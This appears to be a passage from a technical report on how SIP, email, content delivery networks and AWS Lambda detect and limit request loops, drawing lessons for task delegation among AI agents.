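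The 2014 standard requires the devices to carry over both Max-Forwards and Max-Breadth under the same rules as a proxy. It recommends but does not require the Via check, because there can be valid reasons for leaving out the Via entries. Some operators reset the counters on purpose to hide how many hops a call has made. The standard lets administrators decide whether privacy or loop detection matters more. The same conflict arises between competing content delivery companies. A device that hides the history can try to detect loops by itself, but Sparks and colleagues point out that if two such devices are in the same loop, neither will detect it.

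### Slow and partial adoption

Publishing the standard did not ensure that software followed it. Two years before it was final, Heinanen (2006) suggested in *loop detection fix* adding the repaired loop check to OpenSER, a free SIP server later renamed Kamailio. Tetram (2015), a research intern in internet telephony security, told the Kamailio mailing list that he had not seen many implementations of the 2008 standard in free SIP software, and offered to write one.

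A member of the list had already written a script for Max-Breadth and used it in a demonstration of the attack. Without the script, Kamailio used up his laptop's resources and crashed. With it, the server blocked many of the branches, and both the laptop and the network kept working. But the script could not reuse the breadth of finished branches, because only Kamailio's internal transaction module could detect when a branch had failed. The server therefore applied something close to the stricter rule that the standard's designers had rejected. He considered the script incomplete, since a proper version would go on to try the branches it had blocked.

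Some commercial products left even the basic counter off by default. Ribbon, which sells devices that control calls at the edge of a phone network, documents a setting that makes its device use and lower the Max-Forwards value it receives. The setting is off by default, although the 2014 standard requires manufacturers to comply by default. Dialogic's *Support SIP Max Forward in INVITE Message* describes the Max-Forwards header as optional and disabled by default on one of the company's platforms, although Rosenberg's standard makes it mandatory in every request. A single device that resets the counter is enough to make a loop endless, but a few products and one mailing list cannot establish how common such gaps are, and newer versions may differ.

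### Depth, breadth and total

As in SIP, a hop limit on agent delegation restricts total work only when each agent passes a task to one other. If each agent splits its task three ways, five hops produce 363 tasks and ten produce 88,572. Checking for loops would remove only the branches that return to an earlier agent with nothing relevant changed. A cap on simultaneous tasks would protect the servers from overload, but the originator would still pay for all 88,572 tasks if they ran one after another. To limit the bill, the agents would have to share a spending allowance that does not refill when a subtask ends, much like the version of Max-Breadth that SIP's designers rejected.

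## Email: counting Received lines and keeping automatic replies from answering each other

Each mail server that receives an email adds a Received line to the top of the message's header, recording when the message arrived and which machine sent it. These lines form a path record. Emails have no number that falls at each hop, as packets and SIP requests do, but a server can enforce a hop limit by counting the Received lines and refusing a message that has too many.

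Counting Received lines works as long as servers pass on the same message. Some programs, such as out-of-office responders, answer an email with a new message that starts with no Received lines. Two such programs can answer each other forever while the count stays low. Agents also write a new request when they delegate, so email's rules for automatic replies are a closer precedent for delegation than the counters in IP and SIP.

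### How many lines are too many

Each email server sets its own threshold, whereas in IP and SIP the sender chooses the counter's starting value. An attacker therefore cannot give a looping email extra hops. Anyone can add forged Received lines, however, and *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (Klensin and Murchison, 2026) advises against trusting the lines automatically. The drawback of separate thresholds is that the strictest server on the path determines whether a message gets through.

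Mail servers exchange messages using the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP). The current standard, RFC 5321 (Klensin, 2008), covers loop detection in section 6.3. *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (Klensin, 2025), the draft of its successor, carries over text from it and describes counting Received lines as effective, "although rarely optimal". Servers that count these lines should set a high threshold, normally at least 100. They may use another method, but they must have some way of stopping trivial loops.

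The successor is finished but unpublished. In May 2026, the IETF's status page *Revision of core Email specifications* showed it waiting for a document it refers to, Klensin and Murchison's guide to applying the mail standards. The guide has since joined the same publication queue and is waiting for input from its authors.

Software has not always followed the advice to set a high threshold. Bernstein reports in *Envelope information* that administrators typically set sendmail, a widely used mail server program, to refuse messages with more than 25 Received lines. His own program, qmail, allows 100, and counts Delivered-To lines (explained below) towards that number. His examples date from 1998, so current settings may differ. He adds that some legitimate messages have 20 or more Received lines, so a limit of 25 leaves little room. The number of lines can also exceed the number of hops. In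 his sample header, three lines record two transfers, apparently because one server wrote two lines in the same second.

A limit on Received lines can also stop a message that is no longer looping. In May 2007, Youngman described such a case to other users of the mail server Exim in *More intelligent mail loop detection*. A single outside server, with no other machine involved, had repeatedly added Received lines to messages bound for his server. The messages had left the loop by the time they arrived, but his server bounced them because they had collected so many of these lines.

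Youngman asked whether Exim could check if it had received a message before, and accept it the first time regardless of how many Received lines it had. A SIP proxy does a similar check when it looks for its own address in the Via list. The one complication he saw was that he ran several mail servers, and Exim would need to recognize all of them as his.

### Recording addresses as well as servers

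A second complication is that a message may have good reason to visit the same server twice, which in SIP is called a spiral. For example, a server that handles mail for thousands of addresses might send a message to a mailing list elsewhere and receive it back for one of its own users who subscribes to that list.

*Delivered-To Email Header Field* (Crocker, 2022) distinguishes a second visit to a server from a second delivery to an address. Delivering the same copy of a message to the same address twice is "almost certainly not an intended activity". Crocker's example is two mailing lists that are members of each other. A message sent to either list would circulate between them forever.

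*Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997) describes how qmail uses the Delivered-To line. A program that forwards mail for an address adds a new Delivered-To line with that address to every copy it sends. If the header already contains exactly the same line, the program refuses the message.

In a longer example from Crocker, Ann writes to a mailing list. The list sends a copy to a member's alumni address, which forwards it to his mailbox at another provider. The message arrives with three Delivered-To lines, for the list, the alumni address and the mailbox. If the mailbox then forwarded everything to the list, the list program would find its own address at the bottom of the header and stop.

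This check is much simpler than the one in SIP, where a proxy hashes every value that affects its routing decision. A forwarding address usually sends all its mail to the same destinations, so a repeated address usually means a repeated decision. A repeated agent address is much weaker evidence of a repeated decision, since A in the pump example could handle C's request in two different ways.

Delivered-To has been in use since the 1990s, but it is not an IETF standard. Crocker published his specification as an experiment outside the IETF's approval process. He also warns that the lines can compromise privacy because they reveal each address through which a person's mail passes. Someone who forwards a message with its full header may disclose these addresses by accident.

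### Three accounts and 2⁵⁰ bounces

Bernstein's paper shows how badly a hop limit can fail on its own. In its example, a user with accounts on three hosts wants to read all his mail on any of them, so he sets each account to forward to the other two. Someone then sends a message to his account on host 1.

Host 1 sends copies to hosts 2 and 3. Each of these sends two more, and the number of copies doubles at every hop, as in the SIP attack. With a hop limit of 50, the servers refuse the copies after 50 doublings, and every refusal sends an error message, called a bounce, to the person who wrote the original email. That person is due to receive

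2⁵⁰ = 1,125,899,906,842,624

bounces. The cause is a user's attempt at convenience, and the sender who suffers for it has no control over the accounts.

As in SIP, lowering the limit does not solve the problem. Even a limit of 20, which would reject some legitimate mail, allows more than a million bounces.

The Delivered-To header stops the doubling if all three hosts refuse messages that already list their own address in it. Host 2 forwards its first copy to hosts 1 and 3. Host 1 refuses it, and host 3 forwards it to hosts 1 and 2, which both refuse it. This makes three bounces, and the copy that went first to host 3 causes three more in the same way.

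If two of the three hosts check, the message still bounces only a few times, because every loop includes at least one of them. If only one host checks, the other two keep passing the message back and forth until the hop limit stops them, sending another copy to the third host at each pass. Bernstein calls the third host the "unfortunate victim" of the loop and estimates a few hundred bounces with typical hop limits.

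The exact number depends on where the message starts. The table below gives totals for a message sent to host 1, assuming each forward adds one hop and hosts without the check leave existing Delivered-To lines in place.

| Hosts that check Delivered-To | Bounces, limit of 25 | Bounces, limit of 50 | Bounces, limit of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33,554,432 | 1,125,899,906,842,624 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
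| Host 1 only | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Host 2 only, or host 3 only | 602 | 2,452 | 9,902 |
| Host 1 and one other | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Hosts 2 and 3 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| All three | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If one host checks the number of Received lines, the number of bounces grows at most with the square of the hop limit instead of doubling with each hop. A single operator can therefore prevent nearly all the damage without waiting for the others. This depends on the other hosts preserving the Received lines, which they normally do when forwarding a message.

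### A new message starts a new count

A bounce is a new message, which Bernstein explains has an entirely new header and a copy of the failed message in its body. Servers look only in the header when they count Received lines or check Delivered-To lines, so they miss any in the copy.

*Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) describes how automatic replies can cause a loop. Suppose Alice and Bob have both switched on out-of-office replies, and Alice sends Bob a last email before she leaves. Bob's program tells Alice that he is away. Alice's program replies to this notice with its own, and Bob's program replies to that. Each reply is a new message, so if it crosses three servers, it arrives with about three Received lines, no matter how many replies came before it.

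One remedy is to keep the incoming message's history in the reply. Bernstein defines a replier as a program that sends its answer to an address taken from the incoming message. A replier changes the body but preserves the existing Received and Delivered-To lines, so the count continues and a repeated address can still be detected. An agent could similarly copy the path record of the task it received into the task it writes, even if it completely rewrites the request.

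For programs that start a new header, Bernstein has a different rule, based on three classes of message:

1. A normal message has an ordinary return address. If a server cannot deliver it, the server may send a bounce to that address.
2. A bounce has an empty return address. If a server cannot deliver the bounce, it may notify only its own postmaster, the person who looks after the mail system.
3. The notice to the postmaster, called a double bounce, has a special return address that SMTP does not allow. If it fails, nothing further happens. "Triple bounces do not exist," as Bernstein puts it.

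Out-of-office notices, like bounces, belong to the second class. Alice's program therefore has no address for answering Bob's notice, and the exchange ends after one reply.

Every automatic message in qmail must either stay in the same class as the message that caused it, with a higher hop count, or move to a later class, where the count may restart from zero. No program may answer a normal message with an entirely new normal message. Because there are three classes, the count can restart only twice, and with a limit of 100 hops in each class, a chain of automatic messages can have only about 300 steps.

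Like the depth limit in SIP, the rule limits the length of each chain but not how many chains one message can start. If a mailing list has 20 dead addresses and sends its bounces to another list with three, the postmaster gets 60 double bounces for every message to the first list.

Bernstein's design has a further safeguard for servers that only relay mail. A domain can list several mail servers with a preference number for each, and a server may pass a message only to one closer to the recipient. Among listed servers, that means one with a lower number. The number cannot fall forever, so relays that follow the rule and read the same list cannot form a loop. Agents have no comparable number to show that a request, such as B asking C for order figures, has brought the report closer to completion.

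### How the empty return address works

SMTP sends an email's return address in the envelope, which is separate from the visible header. This address can differ from the one in the From line, and servers send reports of failed deliveries to it. If it is empty, servers have nowhere to send a report.

Klensin's draft requires a server that accepts a message and then fails to deliver it to send a notice with an empty return address. It forbids the server from sending any notice about a message whose own return address is empty. The server can decide whether to send a notice by examining only the incoming message, without recognising the text or remembering earlier messages.

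The draft has no third class, although it lets a server record such failures locally. Bernstein added double bounces because a failed bounce usually means that some machine has been sending mail with a faulty return address, which somebody can correct. He reports that some postmasters whose software discarded failed bounces resorted to keeping copies of every bounce. A rule that simply suppresses the last message in a chain can also hide the fault that started the chain.

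### Marking automatic replies

Moore's recommendations, published as RFC 3834, add an Auto-Submitted field that identifies automatic messages even when the return address is not empty. A program that answers a message should set the field to "auto-replied", and a program that sends mail that is not a reply, such as a nightly report, should set it to "auto-generated". The value "no" means that a person wrote the message. Programs should not automatically answer a message marked with any other value, and they must never reply to an empty address.

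An out-of-office program should follow several other rules as well:

- It should not send the same notice to the same person more than once in several days. Moore recommends seven days as the default.
- It should answer only if the absent person's address appears in a field such as To or Cc, which rules out most mail from lists.
- It should send each reply to only one address, so that a reply cannot multiply.

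The seven-day rule requires the program to keep a record of whom it has answered, but it works even if the other program ignores every mark. If Bob's program follows the rule, its exchange with Alice's program stops after her program's first answer. The rule suits out-of-office notices because Alice learns nothing new from a second copy. It would not suit an agent that sells data, since a client may have good reason to ask several questions in an hour.

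Moore accordingly sets different rules for programs that provide a service. The sender of a request to a file retrieval service, for instance, expects an automatic response. Some of these services are meant to take requests from other programs. The seven-day rule does not apply to them, and they may send the answer to the From address or to one given in the request. If a program asks for replies to go to another program, Moore requires it to prevent loops but does not say how.

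Most agents that accept delegated tasks are services of this kind. B exists to answer requests from programs such as A, and C to answer those from programs such as B. If they followed the rule against answering automatic messages, delegation would stop. A field marking a request as written by a program would also be of little use, because nearly every request would have it. Agents would need a field that identifies the kind of request, as the empty return address identifies bounces.

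### Where the rules fail

The empty return address protects against loops only if every server preserves it. Bernstein found that some mail programs could not handle it and replaced it with a host name, so a bounce appeared to have a return address. As a precaution, qmail discards mail addressed to such a name if it would otherwise deliver the mail locally.

Other programs don't record the return address and later invent one, usually by copying the From line. Bounces from a mailing list then go to the subscriber who wrote the message, though only the list's manager can remove the dead address. Moore reported in 2004 that some systems were still sending bounces and other automatic replies to the From address.

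Some gateways between internet mail and other mail systems ignore the envelope and work out the recipients from the visible To and Cc lines. According to the 2008 standard, this has "repeatedly caused mail loops". The To line of a message from a mailing list usually contains the list's own address, so a gateway that relies on it will send the message back to the list. Klensin considers the resulting loop almost inevitable.

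Programmers may also not know about the Auto-Submitted field. Bortzmeyer (2007), in *RFC 3834*, jokes that most automatic responders were written by an intern who had never read the RFC, which is why people who post to a mailing list receive absence notices from strangers. He gives no count, but the field can't protect a program that neither marks its own replies nor checks for marks on incoming mail.

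An attacker can also forge the return address, so that automatic replies go to a victim who never wrote to anyone. Moore says that his recommendations limit the damage but cannot prevent such attacks unless the replying program first verifies who is asking. Bernstein writes that the war on mail loops "can never be won", because other hosts can subvert any method of preventing them.

### What may trigger what

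Counting Received lines can stop a loop only while servers are forwarding the same email. When a program writes a new message, the count is lost unless the program copies it over. Without the count, stopping a loop requires a rule about what the new message may trigger.

Such a rule could work in the pump example if the companies agreed that a commission for a report may trigger requests for data, but a request for data may trigger only a search of the recipient's own records. When C asked A for order figures, A could look them up but could not commission another report from B. The useful spiral would go ahead and the loop could not start, even if A did not recognise its own task in C's wording. But B and C would have to label their requests correctly, and the companies would have to agree on the classes in advance. Three classes were enough for email because a failed delivery rarely needs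 more than two reports. The number of stages in an agent's task may be unknown at the start, and a task that needed a fourth would fail under this rule even if it never returned to the same agent.

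## Content delivery networks: loop detection across competing companies

Content delivery networks (CDNs) compete for the same customers, but they have agreed on how to label web requests. Since 2019, they have had a common standard for detecting requests that circulate among them. Many CDNs previously relied on their own checks, which a single customer could disable.

### How a customer can close a circle

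A CDN is a company whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. A visitor's browser connects to a nearby CDN server, which returns a stored copy of the page if it has one and otherwise fetches the page from the website's own server, called the origin. This makes pages load faster and reduces traffic to the origin. Many CDNs also filter out malicious requests. *Unveiling the Bandwidth Nightmare* (2024) cites reports that nearly a fifth of internet traffic passes through CDNs.

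The customer gives the CDN the origin's address. When a request arrives, the CDN server reads the website's name from the header, looks up that address and forwards the request there. The address may belong to a second CDN. Sullivan's *Preventing Malicious Request Loops* gives the example of a website that uses one company to filter attacks and another to store copies of its pages. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)* (Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan, 2019) notes that customers may also use more than one CDN to save money, compare services or have a backup in case one fails.

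If a customer names CDN B as the origin at CDN A, and A as the origin at B, each request for a page that neither has stored goes back and forth between them. Both companies are doing what their customer asked, and neither can see the other's settings. Ludin and colleagues note that this can happen by accident, because several parties may manage one website's settings, and that the loop is hard to debug. A malicious customer can also create one on purpose. SIP has the same weakness, since its users decide where their provider's proxy forwards calls.

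### Sixteen CDNs and nine private checks

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *Forwarding-Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks*, tested 16 commercial CDNs that offered free or trial accounts, 11 of which required only an email address to register. To find out whether a CDN checked for loops, the researchers placed it in a loop with their own server. If the requests soon stopped, they altered or removed header fields on their server until the requests kept circulating, which revealed which field the CDN relied on.

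Nine of the 16 had some form of loop detection:

| CDN | What it added to a request | When it refused a request |
|---|---|---|
| Akamai | A count of hops | Apparently after 12 hops |
| Tencent | A count of hops | Apparently after 6 hops |
| Alibaba, CloudFront, Level3 | The server's hostname, in the standard Via field | When Via already contained certain text |
| Fastly | The server's hostname, in a field of its own | When the hostname was already there |
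| Incapsula | An internal identifier, in a field of its own | When the field was already there |
| Baidu, Cloudflare | The server's IP address, and a field of their own | When either was already there |

These checks worked as long as the loop stayed inside one company. Unlike the seven CDNs without a check, the nine with one were not open to loops among their own servers. Chen and colleagues consider a detection field a complete defence in this case, because one company controls every server that handles it.

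All 16 CDNs were vulnerable to loops that passed through several of them. MaxCDN let its customers delete any header field from a request, including the marks other CDNs had added to detect loops. When the request returned to a CDN that checked for loops, its mark was gone, so the CDN treated the request as new. One CDN like this in a loop was enough to disable the checks of all the others. It could remove hop counters as well as path records, because both were text in the header. Four other CDNs overwrote the Via field by default, which defeated loop detection only at the three companies that relied on that field.

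Fastly also let customers delete fields, but not its own mark. Fastly could therefore stop a looping request when it returned, even if every other company's mark had been deleted. This protection fails if another member of the loop deletes Fastly's mark. Sullivan describes the simplest case, in which two proxies each add a mark and check for it, but also remove the other's mark from incoming requests, so neither sees its own again.

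### Why one request circulated for five hours

Chen and colleagues sent a single request into a loop of three CDNs (Cloudflare, CDN77 and MaxCDN) and a server of their own. It circulated for more than five hours and passed through their server 17,266 times, or about once per second. More than half of each second was a delay that the researchers had added to limit the load. No defence stopped the request, and the researchers infer that a connection problem between Cloudflare and their server ended it.

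Two ordinary features of web servers might have stopped the loop earlier. The first is a limit on header size. Thirteen of the 16 CDNs added text to a request each time they forwarded it, and all 16 refused requests whose headers were too large, so a looping request would eventually exceed the limit, which makes it an accidental hop limit. In a separate test on one machine running nginx, a common web server, a request looped 511 times in about a tenth of a second before its header became too large. With the limit removed, it looped 28,231 times in five seconds, until the machine had no free connections left. The limit did not stop the loop in the five-hour test because the researchers had set MaxCDN to delete the header fields that would have grown.

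The second is the timeout, which is how long a CDN server waits for an answer before it closes its connection to the next server. In these tests it ranged from 10 seconds to 15 minutes. If each server then closes its own onward connection, the closure spreads around the loop. Closing a connection takes a single packet, so the closure moves faster than the request and eventually catches up with it and ends it. But seven of the 16 CDNs kept working on a request after the sender had disconnected, and one such CDN in the loop stops the closure from spreading. Fastly and CDN77 told the researchers that they did this to improve performance.

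Timeouts can even add traffic if a server retries the request. CloudFront repeated an unanswered request after 30 seconds and again after 60, and each copy started another trip around the loop. The researchers tested this in a loop between a CloudFront server and their own. Their server had received 3,096 requests by the time they shut it down, 156 seconds after they sent the first one.

The same can happen when an agent stops waiting for another agent's answer. Tasks the second agent has already passed on will continue unless it learns of the cancellation and cancels them too. If the first agent sends its request again, two chains may be running at once.

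### What a CDN can do alone

Chen and colleagues sent detailed reports to 12 of the CDNs, and nine replied. Baidu had added its detection field after seeing a few real attacks of this kind, but it had not foreseen that another CDN could undo the protection. Tencent rated the problem high-risk and paid the researchers about $300. CDNs were implementing "their own counter-measures", according to *Forwarding Loop Attacks in Content Delivery Networks* (Wassermann, 2016), a public notice for the CERT Coordination Center, which helps coordinate responses to security flaws.

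Every measure a CDN can take alone has drawbacks. It can give its detection field an encrypted name that changes with every request, so that another CDN's customer cannot write a rule to delete it. This fails if the other CDN forwards only the fields on an approved list. A CDN can also limit requests from each address or account, but an attacker can spread the traffic over many addresses or accounts. Cloudflare worried that an attacker could also use such a limit against innocent customers whose traffic came through the same address of another CDN.

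A CDN could also refuse to forward requests to other CDNs. This would prevent these loops, but the company would need an accurate list of its competitors' addresses, and customers could no longer combine CDNs for legitimate reasons. Chen and colleagues therefore preferred a common detection field that no CDN would let its customers change, and several of the companies agreed.

### Why CDNs did not simply use Via

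The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which browsers use to request web pages, already had a suitable field, called Via. It works like the Via field in SIP, and under the standard, proxies must not tamper with other organisations' entries. After the attack became known, Cloudflare began adding its name to Via and refusing any request whose Via field already contained that name. Sullivan urged other companies to do the same, and warned that a single company that did not comply would leave everyone exposed.

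The plan failed because Via had acquired another use. Some web servers, including nginx by default, don't compress their responses to requests that contain this field. Sullivan had mentioned the problem and advised customers to change the setting. According to Cloudflare's *Preventing Request Loops Using CDN-Loop* (2019), about 8 percent of its enterprise customers had compression problems, and the company switched the check off shortly after introducing it.

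Cloudflare then relied on two other fields, but this check refused a request the first time it came back. Some customers had good reasons for sending a request through Cloudflare twice, such as running programs on its servers that fetched further content through the same network. These requests were spirals in SIP terms, and the customers had to modify them by hand to pass the check.

### The CDN-Loop field

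Ludin and colleagues, who worked at Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare, defined a new field called CDN-Loop, with no earlier uses to conflict with. Nottingham called their proposal a "minimal mechanism" in a July 2018 message to the HTTP working group. It became a standard, RFC 8586, in April 2019.

Each CDN adds its own identifier to the `CDN-Loop` field whenever it forwards a request. A request that passes through CDN A and then CDN B leaves B with the line `CDN-Loop: A, B`. If B's customer has configured B to send the request back to A, A detects the loop by finding its own identifier in the line, and it doesn't need to interpret B's.

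The identifier can be a hostname the CDN controls or a pseudonym. Ludin and colleagues prefer hostnames because two CDNs are unlikely to use the same one by accident. If two CDNs chose the same pseudonym, each could mistake the other's identifier for its own and refuse a legitimate request. A CDN that uses a pseudonym should therefore choose its well-known name or a long random value. A random value works because only the CDN that added the identifier has to recognise it.

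The standard lets each CDN decide how to handle a repeated mark. Unlike the hash in SIP's loop check, a CDN-Loop identifier on its own shows only that the request has visited that CDN before. A CDN that wants to let spirals through can tolerate a certain number of visits, which is in effect a hop limit that counts only visits to one company. If A refuses requests that already carry three of its marks, a loop of five CDNs ends 15 hops after the request first reached A, provided that A adds one mark per visit and nobody deletes the marks. Each CDN can choose a limit that suits its own service without having to agree on a number with the others.

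The number of repeated marks a company should allow can depend on how its network is built. Fastly's *CDN-Loop* explains that a request may collect up to four Fastly marks on its way to the origin, depending on the customer's settings, so refusing every repeated mark could block normal traffic. Envoy's *CDN-Loop header*, a manual page for a proxy program, recommends the strictest setting for most users, under which Envoy refuses any request that already contains the user's mark.

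CDNs that follow the standard must not let their customers change or remove the field. Ludin and colleagues warn that a CDN that allows this remains a danger to all CDNs, whether or not they follow the standard. They add that software usually forwards fields it doesn't recognise, but some programs may need an explicit rule never to remove this one.

Anyone who sends a request can add false marks to it. A false mark cannot keep a loop going, but it can make a CDN refuse a legitimate request. For example, a company in the chain could add a competitor's mark so that the competitor appears to be failing. Ludin and colleagues mention that CDNs could sign the field to prevent forgery, but do not define how.

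### Who has adopted it

Cloudflare reported in March 2019 that CDN-Loop had become its main loop protection and had caused none of the performance problems Cloudflare had with Via. Fastly had also started using the field by then, and its current documentation still describes it. Other companies can also use CDN-Loop on their own servers. Envoy supports it, and GetPageSpeed describes an add-on module for nginx.

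Adoption seems to be uneven. *Add custom headers to origin requests*, an AWS guide to Amazon's CloudFront service, lists Via among the fields that AWS reserves, but not CDN-Loop. CloudFront may still handle CDN-Loop in a way that the guide does not cover. Akamai helped write the standard, but that does not prove that its servers follow it.

It is harder to say how well CDNs now withstand a hostile customer. Chen and colleagues' results predate the standard by three years, and several companies promised changes after the study. CDN77, for instance, said it would stop overwriting Via. Company documentation describes how a single service should behave, but the 2016 attack exploited combinations of services that each behaved as intended. A reliable answer would require a similar test across many of today's CDNs, including those that have not adopted the standard.

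### Recognising only one's own mark

SIP operators had to choose between hiding a call's path and detecting loops. With CDN-Loop, companies can do both, because a list of random identifiers can reveal a loop without naming anyone on the path. In practice, Cloudflare and Fastly put their own names in the field. Ludin and colleagues caution that a CDN can reveal its presence by reacting to its own identifier, and that detailed entries may expose the number of hops inside its network or the names of its servers.

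A company that wanted more privacy could borrow the idea of an encrypted name that looks different to outsiders in every request. The company could still decrypt the name and recognise it as its own.

In the pump example, A could attach such a value to its commission for B. If B copied the value into its request to C, and C copied it into its question for A, A would know that the question resulted from its own commission. B would not have to disclose its suppliers in advance, but A would learn from C's question that B had used C, directly or through someone else.

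Loop detection also depends on B and C copying the mark. A CDN also makes a new request to the origin, but its software normally copies fields it doesn't recognize. An agent that writes a new task would have to copy the mark deliberately. If B left it out, C's question would reach A without a history, like a call that re-enters SIP through a telephone gateway. B has some reason to copy the mark, since a loop would use up B's resources too. But A could not distinguish a question that had lost its mark from one unrelated to A's commission.

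## AWS Lambda: stopping recursive calls on one company's platform

Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), added a loop limit to its Lambda service in July 2023 because customers could run up very large bills when a program triggered itself by accident. To detect loops between CDNs, competing companies had to agree on a common field and leave each other's entries in it unchanged. AWS needed no such agreement because it runs the Lambda servers and writes the software libraries that customers use to reach them.

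### How a function comes to trigger itself

Lambda runs customers' code without requiring them to manage a server. A customer uploads a small program, called a function, and chooses which events start it, such as a new message in a queue or a new file in storage. Each run is called an invocation. AWS charges for every invocation and for every millisecond it lasts, according to PointFive, which sells tools for reducing cloud costs.

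Lambda customers build larger systems by letting one function's output trigger the next. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions* (Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande) describes a function that takes new orders from one queue and should write the updated orders to a second. Because of a wrong setting, it writes them to the first queue instead, and each one triggers the function again. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, a common cause is that the code has separate variables for the source and the target, but both contain the same value.

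In *AWS Lambda*, Cui (2019) describes a similar accident with stored files. A function modified a file and saved it back to the same storage area, which triggered the function again, and the customer received a sizable bill.

A loop can also take up all the simultaneous invocations available to an account, leaving none for the customer's other functions. Customers can cap how many copies of a function run at once, but this doesn't limit the total cost. SIP's Max-Breadth has the same weakness. According to Brazeal's *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer*, written before AWS introduced its limit, a single copy running all night could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Budget alerts didn't help much either, because they arrived a day or more late. Four of the six experienced developers Brazeal interviewed, a tiny sample, had begged a provider to forgive a bill for a runaway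 loop. Brazeal adds that providers often did forgive such bills, which gave them their own reason to prevent loops.

Some customers had already built their own hop limit. Cui's team at the streaming company DAZN published a tool that passed a counter from function to function and stopped the chain at 10 by default. Developers had to add it to their functions themselves, and it could not automatically stop functions that receive queue messages in batches. Brazeal wanted cloud providers to build in a depth limit.

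### Reading the header

AWS already had a header called `X-Amzn-Trace-Id`, which lets customers follow a request through its services. For loop detection, AWS uses a part of this header called Lineage. Puthran and colleagues give this example:

`X-Amzn-Trace-Id:Root=1-645f7998-4b1e232810b0bb733dba2eab;Parent=5be88d12eefc1fc0;Sampled=1;Lineage=43e12f0f:5`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Root | The format version (1), the time the trace began, and a unique identifier |
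| Parent | The step immediately before this one |
| Sampled | Whether AWS is recording details of this trace (1 means yes) |
| Lineage | A hash that stands for the function, and the number of times the same event has invoked it |

http.dev's *X-Amzn-Trace-Id* explains the first three parts, which are for tracing. The time is a hexadecimal count of seconds since the start of 1970, so 645f7998 is May 13, 2023, two months before the launch. The Lineage part shows that the same event has invoked function 43e12f0f five times.

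The exact count is uncertain. *Detect recursive loop and stop run-away AWS Lambda function* (2024) shows a counter that starts at 0, so a value of 5 might appear during the sixth run. Newer headers have an additional number, as in `Lineage=25:a87bd80c:1`, and according to http.dev, AWS has not published what the fields mean. AWS tells customers not to use Lineage directly.

AWS defines a chain of requests as all the invocations that result from one triggering event. Lambda counts how often the same function runs in that chain, whereas Cui's tool counted every step. So a chain of 40 different functions would not reach the limit, because each would run only once. The closest network precedent is a CDN that allows a set number of its own marks in the CDN-Loop field.

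The count has to persist while the function runs and produces a new message. Lambda makes the header available to the function's code, and AWS's library copies it onto every request the function sends to another AWS service. AWS's Rust version of the library does this in a few lines of code. Lambda then increases the count. The function can rewrite the message completely without affecting the count, and its programmer doesn't need to know that the header exists.

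### What happens after about 16 runs

When the same chain has invoked a function about 16 times, Lambda blocks the next invocation. A program that called the function directly and is waiting for a reply receives an error. If no program is waiting, Lambda sends the event to a failure queue, provided the customer has set one up.

A message from an ordinary queue, like the misdirected order, takes longer to reach a failure queue. Lambda retries the delivery and blocks the invocation each time, until the message reaches the queue's limit on delivery attempts and moves to that queue's failure queue. These attempts don't run the function, and Lambda doesn't count them as recursion.

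Once the customer has corrected the setting, someone can process the order from the failure queue, whereas IP keeps no copy of a packet it discards. But the limit can't undo the earlier runs, so if the function emails the buyer on each run, the buyer already has about 16 emails.

The failure queue can cause a loop if the customer has set it to trigger the same function. Lambda stops this loop too, unless the customer has switched detection off. Lambda can also receive several queue messages in one batch. It uses the highest count in the batch and, if that count exceeds 16, drops the whole batch, including any messages that have never looped.

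AWS notifies the customer on a status page and by email, but either notice can take up to three and a half hours. It sends at most one email per function per day, to the account's main contact and its operations contact. Customers can also monitor a count of blocked invocations, which is available immediately. AWS knows whose function it has stopped and sends that customer instructions for fixing it, whereas IP's error reports go to the packet's sender, who usually can't repair the router.

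Stopping a chain doesn't correct the setting that caused it. Each new order starts its own chain, so 1,000 orders would lead to about 16,000 runs. AWS therefore advises customers to set the function's limit on simultaneous runs to zero until they find the fault.

As in SIP, forking would raise the total much faster. If the function wrote two messages back to its queue on each run and both inherited the count, one event would cause 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 runs before every branch reached 16.

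### Where the count is lost

AWS (2023) launched the feature for functions that communicate through its queue service, SQS, or its notification service, SNS. Lambda could also detect functions that call each other directly. AWS (2024) added its file storage service, S3, in October 2024, so the kind of accident Cui described in 2019 remained outside the limit for 15 months after the launch. The feature now also covers custom event buses in EventBridge, a service that passes events between programs.

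Lambda still can't detect a loop in which a function writes to Amazon's DynamoDB database and the change triggers the function again. Ngai and Murari explain in *AWS Lambda introduces recursive loop detection APIs* that every service in the loop must support detection. A single unsupported service breaks the count and hides the loop, much like the telephone gateway that erases a SIP call's history. For these cases, AWS recommends alarms for unusual activity and spending, which is roughly what customers relied on before the limit existed.

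An old library inside the function causes the same problem. Python programs, for example, need version 1.24.46 or later of AWS's boto3 library. If an older version doesn't copy the header, the next message has no history, even if every service in the loop supports detection.

Programs can also interfere with the header. It may come from outside AWS, and AWS notes that an application can remove it from incoming requests to stop users from adding their own trace data. The Rust library leaves any trace header on an outgoing request unchanged, so a function that sets its own header could displace the count. The design therefore protects against accidents more than deliberate tampering. This weakness matters less than it did for CDNs, because a customer who defeats the check normally pays for the resulting loop.

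Some runaway bills don't involve recursion. The FinOps Foundation, a cloud-cost industry group, described a function that kept reprocessing badly formed queue messages. It ran in a development account, where nobody noticed the spike at first, and cost thousands of dollars. Counting recursive calls would not have stopped it, because the function was retrying old messages, not sending new ones. A limit on delivery attempts for each message would have been the right protection.

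### The job that stopped after its 16th run

One customer used two functions to collect data from another company's service, which returned results one page at a time, each with a marker for requesting the next. The first function fetched a page and put the marker in a queue, which triggered the second function. The second function used the marker to fetch the next page and put the new marker in the first function's queue. The two functions were supposed to take turns until there were no more pages, but once AWS introduced its limit, the job stopped after the 16th run.

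The customer was puzzled because neither function wrote to the queue that triggered it. But the two functions and their queues formed a loop, and Lambda's check also covers loops with more than one function.

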